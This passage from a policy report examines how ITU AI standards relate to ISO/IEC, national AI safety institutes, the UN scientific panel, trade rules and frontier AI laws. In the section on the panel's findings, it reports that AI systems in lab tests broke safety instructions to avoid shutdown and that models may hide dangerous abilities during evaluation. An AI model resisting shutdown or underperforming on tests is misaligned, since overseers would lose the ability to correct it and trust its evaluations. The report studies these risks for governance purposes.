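3. Strengthen an inclusive community to develop and apply standards for the design, deployment and governance of AI.
4. Improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and other capacity building.

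None of these has a deadline or a measurable target. The second commits the organisations only to a better understanding of human rights, although the explanation below it adds that standards "should be developed considering human rights". The introduction lists "safe" and "secure" among the qualities that the digital future should have. The statement doesn't mention severe risks or powerful models, or say which organisation should do what.

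ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) is timestamped 9:00 on the summit's opening morning, so the participants can't have negotiated the text there. It expresses the position of three organisations rather than 49 countries.

The third commitment, to standards for the governance of AI, became more awkward for the ITU less than eleven months later, when the United States asked the Doha conference to ban ITU work in support of AI governance.

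### Where the projects overlap

The table shows five subjects on which the ITU's AI work meets that of ISO or IEC.

| Subject | ITU | ISO or IEC | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital certificates | X.509 | ISO/IEC 9594-8 | Common text |
| Image compression with AI | JPEG AI | JPEG AI | Joint project |
| Evaluating language models | F.748.44 and F.748.77 | Proposals 26200 and 42119-8 | Separate work |
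| Security of AI systems | Draft X.2211 | Final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 | Separate work |
| Robots at electrical sites | Focus group documents | Two IEC proposals from July 2026 | Separate work |

In the first two cases the organisations avoided a conflict by writing one text. They have not announced how they will settle the other three.

Project 26200 is the ISO/IEC project closest to the ITU's benchmark for foundation models. ISO/IEC described it as a standard for evaluating large language models, including their performance, bias and risks. A ballot on it closed on 9 December 2025, and by 27 January 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as a preliminary item, the stage before a formal project. The proposal probably failed to win enough support in the ballot, but the record gives no reason, so the outcome isn't evidence that SC 42 deferred to the ITU. The proposal excluded proprietary models, which would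 have left out most of the leading American ones.

Overlapping security standards create extra work for companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares ISO/IEC 27090 with two European drafts on similar matters and finds that a company has to work out for itself how the requirements correspond, with no official confirmation that it is right. If the ITU approves X.2211, companies will have another text to compare.

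The overlap on robots looks like the easiest to fix. The ITU's focus group is describing how such robots would be used, while the IEC proposals cover a wheeled robot and a docking station for drones, both for inspecting substations. The IEC has written electrical standards for over a century, so it would be the natural body to set standards for the equipment, and the ITU could concentrate on how the robots communicate.

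### Do the bodies complement each other, or do sponsors shop around?

The official view is that each organisation contributes what it knows best. The ITU understands networks and has governments as members, while SC 42 can draw on nearly every industry. IEC secretary-general Philippe Metzger told Stokel-Walker that linked international standards give their users credibility and access to markets. The common texts support this view, since nobody would gain from having two incompatible kinds of website certificate.

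But sponsors also have good reasons to compare the rules before they file a proposal. China Telecom's benchmark for foundation models took less than a year at the ITU, while an SC 42 proposal in the July 2026 list was on a 36-month schedule. At SC 42, the benchmark would also have needed a two-thirds vote and experts from five countries before the main work could start.

American developers have reasons to prefer working through ISO and IEC. They are nearly absent from the ITU group that wrote the benchmark, but ANSI gives them a well-organised way into SC 42. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, called for global standards on testing advanced general-purpose AI. It wanted these to be consistent with existing ISO/IEC standards and to extend them.

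China is active in ISO and IEC as well as the ITU, so the venues do not divide neatly between China and the West. A Chinese expert leads one of SC 42's main working groups, SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and JTC 1 chose Chengdu for its November 2025 plenary. There is also no documented case of a sponsor taking an AI text to the ITU after SC 42 had refused it, or the reverse. The evidence shows that sponsors have an incentive to seek out the more favourable venue, but not that they do so.

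The official view works well where a subject, such as network quality, clearly belongs to one organisation, or where two organisations already maintain a standard together. The testing of general-purpose models doesn't clearly belong to either ITU or SC 42, because it isn't especially a telecommunications matter and SC 42 built much of its work around narrower systems. The choice of venue for such testing standards probably depends more on where a sponsor expects to succeed.

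For a standard on dangerous capabilities, SC 42 currently looks more promising than the ITU. The United States would have little reason to oppose a text based on the INCITS project, and China would need at least a dozen allies to block it. The drawback is that the first draft would come from a project that the Frontier Model Forum is already promoting, and the Forum's members are among the companies that the standard would have to restrain.

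## How does the ITU connect with national AI safety institutes and the UN scientific panel?

The ITU helps run the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but it appears to have no formal link with national AI safety institutes. To draft a standard on dangerous capabilities, it would need to know what the most capable models can do and which tests reveal it. The ITU has no laboratory and can't make developers hand over a model, so it would have to get this evidence from someone else. The institutes have the most direct evidence because they test advanced models themselves, while the panel only reviews existing research.

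### Testing models before release

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing AI models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

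By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, which can reveal abilities that a refusal would hide. If a tester asks a public chatbot to write an attack on an internet router and it declines, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the attack or what would happen if a thief stole the model and removed the safeguard.

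Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the models in classified environments. Its testers presumably need security clearance, which could also let them compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or software flaws. An ITU study group couldn't do classified testing because its drafts circulate among all participating governments, and the ITU's members include the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

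The institutes still depend on developers' cooperation. Nextgov describes CAISI's earlier agreements as voluntary. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

### A network of ten members

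The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

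NIST made a similar change in May 2026, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). "Safety" had also disappeared from the title of the ITU's New Delhi resolution. At the institutes, though, the names changed more than the work, since CAISI signed its new testing agreements after the change.

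The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among them. Singapore is on the UN's list of small island developing states, but it is richer than most of the other members. Brazil, China and India are not listed, although the network planned discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026.

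China's absence is the most serious because Chinese companies build some of the most capable models. Many Chinese models have public weights, so the network's testers can download and examine them without permission. But the testers have no announced way to test a Chinese model before its release, and Chinese experts have no formal role in setting the network's methods.

### What the joint tests showed

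The network's members have run three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, they tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They recorded their settings, such as limits on output length, then debugged the code together and compared results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* gives lessons on how to run such tests and how differences in method affect the results, but does not judge whether the model was dangerous.

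A small difference in test settings can change the result. If a question needs 300 words of reasoning and one laboratory cuts the model off after 200, that laboratory will record a failure. Another laboratory with a higher limit may record a correct answer from the same model. Two governments could then disagree about a risk only because their laboratories set different limits.

The exercise published in February 2025 examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Kenya took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

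In July 2025 the network published results from tests of AI agents. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. Cybersecurity is the closest of these to frontier risk. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI describes the aim as building common practices for testing agents, so this exercise too was mainly about method.

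The published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises include every member of the network except the United States. The lists may be incomplete, but the omission is odd because CAISI, the US institute, has so much access to unreleased models.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, for independent testers. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark, keep useful logs and make results comparable. Making results comparable includes paying attention to the model's settings and the scoring rules, issues of the kind that came up in the pilot.

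Three members also published papers on open questions. France's institute advises testers with little time or money to ask first which decision a result would change. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute says testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test data on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards.

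### How could a test become an ITU standard?

The Canadian approach would suit an ITU standard, which could publish the method and leave the dangerous questions with the laboratories.

So far, the institutes' clearest route to a standard is through NIST. NIST (2026) says the early consensus among the network's members reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft practices for automated benchmark tests. The network's guidance also builds on a NIST document. A task group in the NIST AI Consortium is working on a "zero draft" for AI testing, an early text intended as a starting point for a standards committee. NIST has said CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so other members have reason to read these drafts as negotiating positions as well as science.

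An American draft would probably go to ISO and IEC's SC 42, where American organisations are well placed. The United States is unlikely to take one to the ITU after asking the Doha conference to ban ITU work that supports AI governance.

Another government could bring the network's testing methods to the ITU. Nine of the network's ten members are ITU Member States, and the tenth, the European Union, has no vote there. Suppose South Korea wanted a standard for testing whether an AI agent can break into a phone network. Its institute would write up a method from the joint exercises, leaving out the attack details. The government would submit it to Study Group 17 as a proposed work item and offer one of the testers as editor. Other ITU members would then comment on a method that several governments had already tried.

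South Korea is a plausible sponsor because one of its experts led the drafting of the 2024 Asia-Pacific safety proposal. Kenya is another, because it took part in the language and agent tests and the African regional group for Study Group 17 could adopt Kenya's text as a joint paper. That would give African governments a proposal that drew on their own experts' experience.

There is no sign that any government has tried this, and neither the ITU nor the network has announced a formal link. The institutes refer to future coordination with "standards bodies" but don't name the ITU. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommended connecting the UN's work on AI with the institutes' network. Her recommendation suggests that the two weren't yet strongly linked.

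### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution. Governments adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute founded by panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio. Their yearly report is meant to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

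Consensus broke down when governments had to approve the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The count does not include the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the panel's Russian member.

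According to Broadband Breakfast, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went far beyond what the UN was authorised or qualified to do. She also said that the selection had not been transparent and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two Americans nonetheless sit on the panel. A similar objection lay behind the American proposal in Doha eight months later, so moving a frontier-risk proposal from the ITU to another UN body would not avoid American opposition.

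The ITU helped select the panel's members, reviewing more than 2,600 candidates with UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The ITU told its Council in March 2026 that the same three bodies form the joint secretariat for the panel and the Dialogue. Its staff have worked with the panel's co-chairs to set up working groups, and they coordinated the first Dialogue with UNESCO.

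This role gives the ITU contacts and early knowledge of the panel's plans, but little control. The technology envoy's office coordinates the panel's secretariat, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Two of the nine rapporteurs for the 2026 report came from the ITU. Yet when the panel lists places where governments, developers and scientists already discuss advanced AI, its examples of standards bodies are SC 42 and the IEEE, and it mentions the ITU's AI for Good summit only as a conference.

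### What the panel found on severe risks

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members warn that AI's capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They find no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

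The panel is particularly concerned about evaluation because models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and could hide a dangerous ability during a test. It concludes that existing oversight can't adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents, since it lacks reliable ways to detect a model that conceals its abilities or intentions. Test standards face the same problem, because a laboratory could follow every step correctly and still certify a model that had deliberately underperformed to hide a dangerous ability.

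The evidence on cyberattacks is the most relevant to the ITU. The panel cites a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws. The best models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1 per cent of them, up from 22.6 per cent a year earlier. One model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets. Study Group 17's experts would immediately understand this kind of problem.

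The panel is less certain about biological and chemical weapons. Its members say that AI is lowering the expertise these weapons require, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the panel does not cover military uses of these technologies.

A government could cite these findings at the ITU to support a new study Question on AI and attacks on networks. The panel also calls for evaluation standards to develop alongside the use of AI agents, and for measurable requirements for human oversight. But the report doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many attempts to allow or what score should cause concern, so an editor would need the institutes for those details.

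### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

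Six months earlier, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. The organisers partly avoided this by mixing panel discussions with short speeches and alternating governments with companies and civil society. This format left each speaker very little time. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the session on safe AI, a member of the scientific panel had three minutes to explain four findings and answer a question about who bears the cost of fragmented rules. The moderator cut her off before she could answer the question, but she returned to it in her closing remarks.

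Some speakers in that session made practical proposals. Costa Rica's representative asked for common terms, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests before the 2027 Dialogue. She also asked for steps towards countries accepting each other's tests and audits, and for ways to verify AI agents' identities and revoke their permissions, which the ITU's new focus group on agents is already meant to study. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that if an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn from it.

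A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that agreement on words isn't enough. According to him, "transparency" in an ISO standard means that a model's output should be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. His company had tried using an AI model to match such requirements and found it much harder than expected.

Finlay recalled that, the day before, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. The official outcome was more general. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement from the Co-Chairs' Summary: AI's benefits, weighed against its risks; the divides between countries; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. None of the four mentions weapons,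 cyberattacks or loss of control.

CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says civil society groups had wanted the summary to go further and had asked for it to include "red lines", including a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the meeting as a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. That seems fair, but the Dialogue gave the ITU no instruction and no test method. The 2026 Dialogue took place alongside the ITU's summit, but the next one, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be in New York alongside a UN forum on science and development. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. South Korea also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so it could take up Finlay's suggestion.

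### Is the panel independent?

The most detailed criticism came from *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and she moderated a discussion at the Dialogue the day before the article appeared.

In the article, Tucker and colleagues mainly criticize how little the panel discloses about its funding and its members' interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it publishes no declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of capture. They want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and a firewall between the panel and the technology envoy's office, which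 has its own policy mandate.

They also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests, yet uses figures from developers and groups close to them. They add that the report presents a broad consensus and gives little sign of where 40 experts disagreed. They think it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence, and that this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

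The last point is weaker than the others, because the report has long sections on human rights, children, languages and the economy, and only a fairly small part covers severe risks. The complaint about developers' figures is harder to answer. The cyberattack findings that would be most useful to the ITU rest largely on what companies have published about their own models, and outsiders often lack the access to check them.

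The panel does not appear to have replied directly. In its preliminary report, released a week before the article, the panel had said that its members promised not to accept instructions from governments or anyone else. Readers can't tell from that promise whether a member owns shares in an AI company or receives research money from one.

Tucker and colleagues direct their call for a firewall at the envoy's office, but the same reasoning applies to the ITU. The ITU has its own AI programme, and it mentioned its request for more AI funding in the same document where it described its work for the panel.

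Governments argued about the panel's independence before it existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose guiding role and more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries strongly opposed giving governments any influence. A country with few AI researchers may see nomination by its government as its only way to get someone on the panel, while a scientist may see it as a way for governments to suppress findings they dislike.

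### Small clubs and universal bodies

The table compares the institutes' network, the UN panel and ITU-T.

| | Institutes' network | UN scientific panel | ITU-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nine countries and the EU | 40 experts from 37 countries | Any of 194 governments, plus paying organisations |
| Access to models | Some members test unreleased ones if developers agree | Relies on existing research | Depends on what members submit |
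| Speed | Three joint exercises in about eight months | First report within four months of first meeting | About two years for a typical standard |
| Product | Methods and guidance for testers | Assessments without policy advice | Voluntary standards |

A universal body can move fast when few members object. The ITU's foundation-model benchmark took less than a year, while the institutes' network needed well over a year to produce its first guidance. The UN scientific panel also worked quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it with the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six to seven years. That longer cycle gives outside experts time to review the drafts thoroughly, and the AI panel gave up such review by producing its first report so quickly.

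A single government can act even faster. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, compelled Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues call this a reckless use of executive discretion, because no statutory process governed either the order or its reversal. People in other countries lost access to the models, and their governments had no say.

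The institutes have a clear advantage in access to models, which adding more members would probably reduce. A developer may trust one government with an unreleased model that has reduced safeguards, but is much less likely to trust 194 governments with it.

Universal bodies have the stronger claim to speak for countries that use AI without building it. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But the ITU's own meetings show that a right to attend does not guarantee influence. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said in July that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach for now.

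To combine these strengths, the institutes could develop a test and the ITU could turn it into a standard that a regulator without a laboratory could require. Broader membership would also help, and the panel suggests building new national and regional institutes. But China has had no part in the network's joint exercises, so it would first see such a test as a finished Western draft. Under the ITU's traditional approval process, China's opposition alone would be enough to block it.

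## How could an ITU norm come to bind an AI developer?

Every ITU-T Recommendation carries a notice that compliance is voluntary. Under the same notice, a user complies only by meeting all of the Recommendation's mandatory provisions. A Recommendation can therefore contain strict rules, but somebody outside the ITU has to make a developer follow them. That could be a legislature, a government that buys software, a private customer, or the developer itself if it makes a promise that a regulator can enforce.

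### National law and government purchasing

The most direct route is a national law. A regulator can copy a Recommendation's text into a regulation, or cite its number and require compliance. If the regulation cites a particular edition, later revisions have no effect until the country updates its rules. If it cites the latest edition, an ITU study group can in effect change national law, which makes many legislators uncomfortable.

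Government purchasing is usually quicker because it doesn't need a new law. A ministry can write the standard into a tender, and the contract then binds the winning bidder. A developer that doesn't want the contract can ignore the standard.

A third route exists only for radio. The Radio Regulations incorporate some of the radio sector's Recommendations by reference, which makes those texts binding under the treaty. The 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations, by contrast, state that references to the standards of ITU-T's predecessor do not give those standards the treaty's legal status. ITU-T writes most of ITU's AI standards, so those standards have no comparable route. Governments would have to revise the 1988 treaty to create one, and they have disagreed about revising it since the 2012 conference.

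### Trade rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can give a voluntary standard more weight than its drafters intended. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis if they exist or are nearly complete. Article 2.5 adds an incentive to follow them. If a regulation follows such a standard and pursues a listed aim, other governments must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise. The listed aims include national security, safety and preventing deception.

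The European Union lost a case brought by Peru under these rules in 2002. The EU allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", while a voluntary international food standard also allowed others under names such as "Peruvian sardines". The EU changed its rule after losing. A government that required AI agents to carry ITU-standard certificates could expect the same rules to help it if a developer's home country complained.

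The exceptions are wide, though, since a government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. Dalmia's *‘Relevant’, ‘International’, and ‘Standards’ Under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement* also points out that Article 2.4 of the agreement doesn't define "relevant international standards". The ITU's foundation-model benchmark is arguably irrelevant to a law on weapons tests, since it measures something else.

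The agreement covers goods, but a chatbot used over the internet may legally be a service, and services fall under separate, looser rules. The agreement also excludes government purchasing. Governments nonetheless treat some AI rules as falling under it. According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024), they have notified AI regulations to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, where other governments can question them.

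None of this obliges a country to regulate AI. It only affects what a regulation contains once a country decides to have one, and it can weaken safety rules as well as strengthen them. Suppose the ITU adopted a lax standard for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and Brazil then required stricter tests. A developer's home government could object that Brazil should have used the ITU's standard. Brazil would have a good answer if it could show that the lax test missed dangerous models, but it would have to spend time and money on the dispute. Such disputes are also hard to resolve, because the WTO's appeals body has had no judges for years, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

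### Certificates, customers and courts

Large customers can require suppliers to meet a standard without state involvement. A bank might refuse to give an AI agent access to its accounts unless the supplier could show that the agent's identification followed an ITU standard. Philippe Metzger of the IEC told Stokel-Walker that linked international standards also make a company "more bankable", presumably because lenders and investors see less risk.

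Customers already have a standard for managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 42001. The ITU's benchmark for foundation models has no known pass mark, but a customer could write its own minimum score into its contract with the developer.

The ITU's security texts also compete with those of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). DSIT, the British technology ministry, announced in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that it would take the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. A customer that wants secure AI may therefore ask for the ETSI text before the ITU has approved its own.

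Courts are a less predictable route. In many countries, a judge deciding whether a company was negligent can consider recognised standards. If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to cause harm, victims might cite an ITU security standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A court would be unlikely to give the standard much weight unless it were well known in the industry, and American developers have had little involvement in drafting the ITU's AI standards.

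### What frontier AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all refer to standards and cover severe risks from the most capable models. The two American laws apply most of their duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

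*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define "international standards", so an ITU Recommendation should qualify as easily as an ISO/IEC text.

But the duty is only to describe an approach, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it reviews international standards each year and has found none suitable for its models. A California State Assembly analysis found that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures.

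The stronger duty requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If it wrote that it protects model weights in line with a particular ITU standard, and then didn't, it could face a civil penalty. California would in effect be enforcing an ITU text, but only because the developer had chosen to cite it. A cautious lawyer would advise the developer to promise less, such as only to "consider" the standard.

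SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to consider thresholds used in international standards when it recommends each year whether to update definitions such as that of "frontier model". If federal law has a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The ITU currently has no threshold for frontier models that the department could consider.

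The clause in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating the standards. This makes a one-line answer riskier. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

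Neither state lets a developer follow an ITU standard instead of the law's own requirements. Both allow substitutes only for the incident reporting requirements, and only federal rules can qualify. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the federal rules must be "substantially equivalent" or stricter, and that the New York regulator decides which ones qualify. A common ITU form for incident reports could still be useful if a federal agency adopted it.

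**European Union.** EU law gives standards much more legal force but is stricter about where they come from. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, authorities must presume that a model meets the Act's obligations if it follows a "harmonised standard" covering them. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. It also lists the ITU, ISO and IEC as the international standardisation bodies, so an ITU Recommendation is an international standard in EU law rather than a European one, and can't give a developer the presumption.

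ISO and IEC texts can't do so directly either, but they have an easier route. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European bodies can adopt an ISO standard in full under an existing agreement, and that the EU prefers to build on international standards where they fit its law. But the Commission judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differed from what the Act requires for quality management, and asked for a new text. European standards bodies adopted the new text on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

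An ITU editor's most promising way to influence EU law is probably a common text with ISO and IEC. A European body could then adopt the ISO/IEC version, which would have the same content.

That opportunity may be years away for the most capable models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that the Commission has postponed standards for general-purpose AI, possibly until at least 2030, because it wants to test its code of practice first. Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets developers rely on that code. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify whose protocols.

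ITU standards could play a small role under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its recitals state that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions. The ITU's draft security standard, X.2211, might cover part of the code's chapter on protecting models, but the foundation-model benchmark covers none of the tests for severe risks. When developers identify those risks, the code directs them to consider information from bodies the EU's AI Office has endorsed, and its example is the network of AI safety institutes.

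| Law or code | How it refers to standards | Does an ITU text qualify? | What takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer describes its approach to incorporating them | Probably, but the developer can choose whether to follow it | Federal rules on incident reports and definitions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer describes in detail how it handles incorporating them | Probably, on the same terms | Federal rules on incident reports |
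| EU AI Act | Harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance | Only if a European body adopts its content | European standards |
| EU code of practice | Signatories may be able to rely on international standards | Yes, as far as it covers the code's provisions | The code's own measures |

If European standards bodies fail to deliver standards, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Under the Commission's text of *Article 41*, following these also gives a presumption of compliance. So even a long delay in Europe wouldn't necessarily leave room for an ITU text.

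### How the Radio Regulations work

The ITU has one strong precedent for binding technical rules, the Radio Regulations, which require governments to coordinate transmitters that could interfere with other countries' radio services. If Ghana wanted to license a company to operate a communications satellite above the equator, the process would be roughly as follows.

1. Ghana sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the satellite's planned position, frequencies, power and coverage area.
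2. The Bureau publishes the data and identifies countries whose systems the satellite might disturb. Governments have four months to comment.
3. Ghana negotiates with the governments concerned. It might agree to lower the power or point an antenna elsewhere.
4. Ghana formally notifies the frequency assignment. The Bureau examines whether it conforms to the international table of frequencies and whether Ghana has completed the required coordination. If an agreement is missing, the Bureau can examine the probability of harmful interference.
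5. If the findings are favourable, the Bureau records the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register. Other governments must then take it into account when they license their own stations.

Ghana must normally bring the assignment into use within seven years of starting the process, or it loses its claim. If a neighbour refuses to agree, the Bureau can still record the assignment in some cases, provided that Ghana stops any harmful interference it causes to the neighbour's system.

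Most transmitters never go through this process. A taxi company's radio in central Brazil won't disturb anyone abroad, so a Brazilian licence is enough.

The ITU can't fine a government that breaks the rules. Governments mostly comply because registration protects their own services, and because a country that ignores its neighbours' frequencies can expect them to ignore its own. Satellite companies also want to comply because a bank is unlikely to finance a satellite that may have no usable frequencies. The treaty is much easier for governments to accept because the ITU's Constitution leaves them free to run their own military radio installations, although they should follow the rules as far as possible.

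Compliance is far from perfect. In 2024 several European governments complained to the ITU about interference with their satellites. The Radio Regulations Board, a panel of elected experts, considered evidence that the signals came from Russia and called on Russia to stop, but it could do little more.

### Does the radio analogy work for AI?

A similar treaty could require governments to notify the ITU before a company releases a powerful model, submit the model's test results and wait for an examination. This procedure would be easy enough to draft, but the reasons it works for radio mostly don't apply to AI.

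Radio interference is often mutual, so both operators gain from an agreement. But a developer that skips a test for weapons risks saves time and may reach the market first, and its model works no worse. Any harm falls mainly on strangers. A catastrophe could also hurt the developer's own country, which gives its government some reason to cooperate, but that danger is uncertain and shared with other countries, while the lead over a rival is immediate.

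Interference is also fairly easy to detect. A television company notices when its picture disappears, and engineers can often locate the transmitter responsible. By contrast, investigators may never learn that a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen. A stolen copy of a model can run in secret, and the UN scientific panel warned that a model may hide a dangerous ability during a test.

Engineers can predict interference before a satellite launches. In empty space, doubling the distance cuts a signal's strength to a quarter, so the Bureau can estimate a satellite's effect on another system from power, distance and antenna data. No similar formula predicts the harm an AI model could cause. The closest equivalent to transmitter power is the amount of computing used in training, which the California and New York laws use as their threshold. A company can measure it fairly well, but it is a poor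 guide to how dangerous a model is. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls just below the threshold regardless of its capabilities.

Registration would also give an AI developer only an entry in a list, whereas a satellite operator gets international protection for a scarce frequency. New York will soon impose a similar requirement by barring large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. But the information the law lists is mainly names, addresses, owners and contacts, which would help a regulator reach the company after an accident but not learn what the model could do.

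The analogy works best for AI agents that deal with other companies' systems, because a bank, for example, can refuse an agent that has no valid certificate. Agent identity may therefore be the easiest area in which to turn an ITU standard into a real obligation.

### A hypothetical case: agent identity in Kenya

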